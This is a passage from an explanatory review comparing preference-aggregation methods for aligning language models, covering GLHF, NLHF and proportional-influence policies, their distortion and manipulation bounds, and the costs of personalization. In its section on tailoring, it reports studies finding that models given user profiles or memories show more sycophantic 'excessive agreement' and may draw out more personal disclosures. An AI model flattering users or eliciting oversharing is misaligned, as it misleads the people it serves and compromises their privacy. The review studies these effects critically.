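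Across all coffee drinkers, GLHF's distortion was 0.99 and NLHF's was 1.01, so knowing the groups did little for the average drinker and mainly changed who was served well. The improvement over the uniform lottery was also small. Brodkey and colleagues chose some groups because those groups disagreed with the population, which favours a method that can tell them apart. They had also explored the coffee data before choosing the groups, and they did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. The experiments are good evidence that a shared lottery can neglect groups with unusual tastes, but weak evidence about how much GLHF would help with a language model's open-ended answers.

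### One policy with proportional influence

A developer may not know which groups users belong to, or may not want to treat them differently. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, keep a single policy but aim to produce each response about as often as users rank it first. The ideal would be to produce a randomly chosen user's favourite, but win rates don't reveal how many users have each favourite. For example, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two to one, in both of these populations:

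- one third of users rank a > b > c, one third b > a > c and one third c > a > b
- two thirds of users rank a > b > c and one third c > b > a

In one population a third of users like b best, and in the other nobody does.

A response's lowest win rate is an upper limit on the share of users who like it best, because those users choose it against every other response. Kim and colleagues therefore use a policy that produces each response in proportion to its lowest win rate. In the earlier cycle of a, b and c, the lowest win rates are 25%, 40% and 35%, which are exactly the sizes of the three groups. The equilibrium policy produces the same responses 30%, 50% and 20% of the time. Kim and colleagues' policy also matches the group sizes exactly when there are only two responses.

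In the two populations above, the lowest win rates of responses a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy produces response a half of the time and responses b and c a quarter of the time each. Every response gets at least three quarters of its proportional share in both populations. In general, this fraction is at least 1 divided by the sum of the lowest win rates, and the developer can calculate that bound from the data.

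Proportional influence also limits what a group can gain by lying. Suppose x, y and z are the favourites of 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of users, who are indifferent between the other two responses. The equilibrium policy always produces x. If the supporters of z pretend to prefer y to x, they create a cycle, and the equilibrium policy produces z 94% of the time. Under proportional influence, the same lie raises z only from 33% to 37%. Kim and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

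The policy no longer always produces a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always do so and also guarantee every group a share, as the case of 51% against 49% shows. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their policy won 60% of comparisons with a uniform lottery, while NLHF won 77%. But their policy gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas NLHF gave some films nothing. The test did not measure average utility.

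The proportional guarantee can also be very weak. If all win rates among 100 responses are 50%, half of users may rank one response first and the other half may rank it last. The policy produces that response 1% of the time, a fiftieth of its 50% share, and no method that learns only from win rates can guarantee more. The definition counts only first choices, so it doesn't matter whether users who miss out on their favourite get their second choice or their last.

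The rule assumes that users make no errors, which is a more serious problem for welfare. Suppose everyone gets utility 1 from one response and 0 from each of 999 others, and β is 4.6. Each useless response still wins 1% of its comparisons with the good one, and these win rates add up to about 10. The policy therefore produces the good response only 9% of the time, while the equilibrium policy always produces it. The loss grows without limit as more useless responses are added, so the rule has no distortion guarantee like the equilibrium's.

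Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that multiplies each response's lowest win rate u by e^(κu), where κ sets the sharpness, and then rescales. At κ = 10, the good response in this example gets more than 99.9% of the probability, and a 51 to 49 split becomes 56 to 44. This looks like a sensible compromise for these two cases, although a larger κ weakens the proportional guarantee.

They also trained a three-billion-parameter language model. On questions about favourite colours, the most proportional version beat the untrained model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO, and its least represented colour got only 9% of its share. On general prompts where simulated users preferred different styles, the win rates were 84% and 85%, and the least represented group got 50% of its share instead of 38%. Those shares are less reliable because they depend on GPT-4.1's classification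 of the responses.

### The costs of tailoring answers

Serving groups separately can reinforce what their members already believe. If the members of a group prefer answers that agree with them, the group's own equilibrium policy will produce such answers, and this counts as a success under the welfare guarantee because utility is inferred from choices. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for tailoring but accepts that it can create filter bubbles, lock in people's values and make manipulation easier. The paper proposes letting answers vary between users only within safety limits that apply to everyone. GLHF's common KL budget limits how far any group's lottery can move from the reference policy, but staying close to that policy does not make an answer safe or balanced.

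Studies of assistants that use personal profiles and memories provide direct evidence of these effects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models information about users and asked questions that didn't require it. On average, measures of irrelevant personal references worsened by 46%, narrowed options by 42% and excessive agreement by 62%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more excessive agreement when models used a memory system than when they read the earlier conversations. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in excessive agreement from memory profiles in Llama 4 Scout. It also notes that a model can take a user's political views into account while still presenting alternatives. None of these studies tested GLHF, which uses a few coarse groups rather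 than a detailed profile.

The other main drawback is the loss of privacy, since GLHF must know each user's groups both during training and when it answers. Tailored answers may also lead users to reveal more about themselves. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that people may overshare with a model that seems human. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a survey the user had completed, and some had no personal information.

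The number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.25 a day with the memory chatbot and 0.16 a day with the chatbot that had no personal information. Participants with the memory chatbot did not report disclosing more, which suggests they may not have noticed. The evidence is modest, because the average difference over the five days narrowly missed statistical significance. The survey chatbot, which is closer to GLHF's fixed groups, showed no such difference. Akbulut and colleagues found no effect of either kind of tailoring on how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it or how much they regretted sharing information.

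Proportional influence needs no information about the individual user, so it avoids these privacy problems. But it serves everyone the same lottery, and in the example with two opposed halves, average utility is only 1/2.
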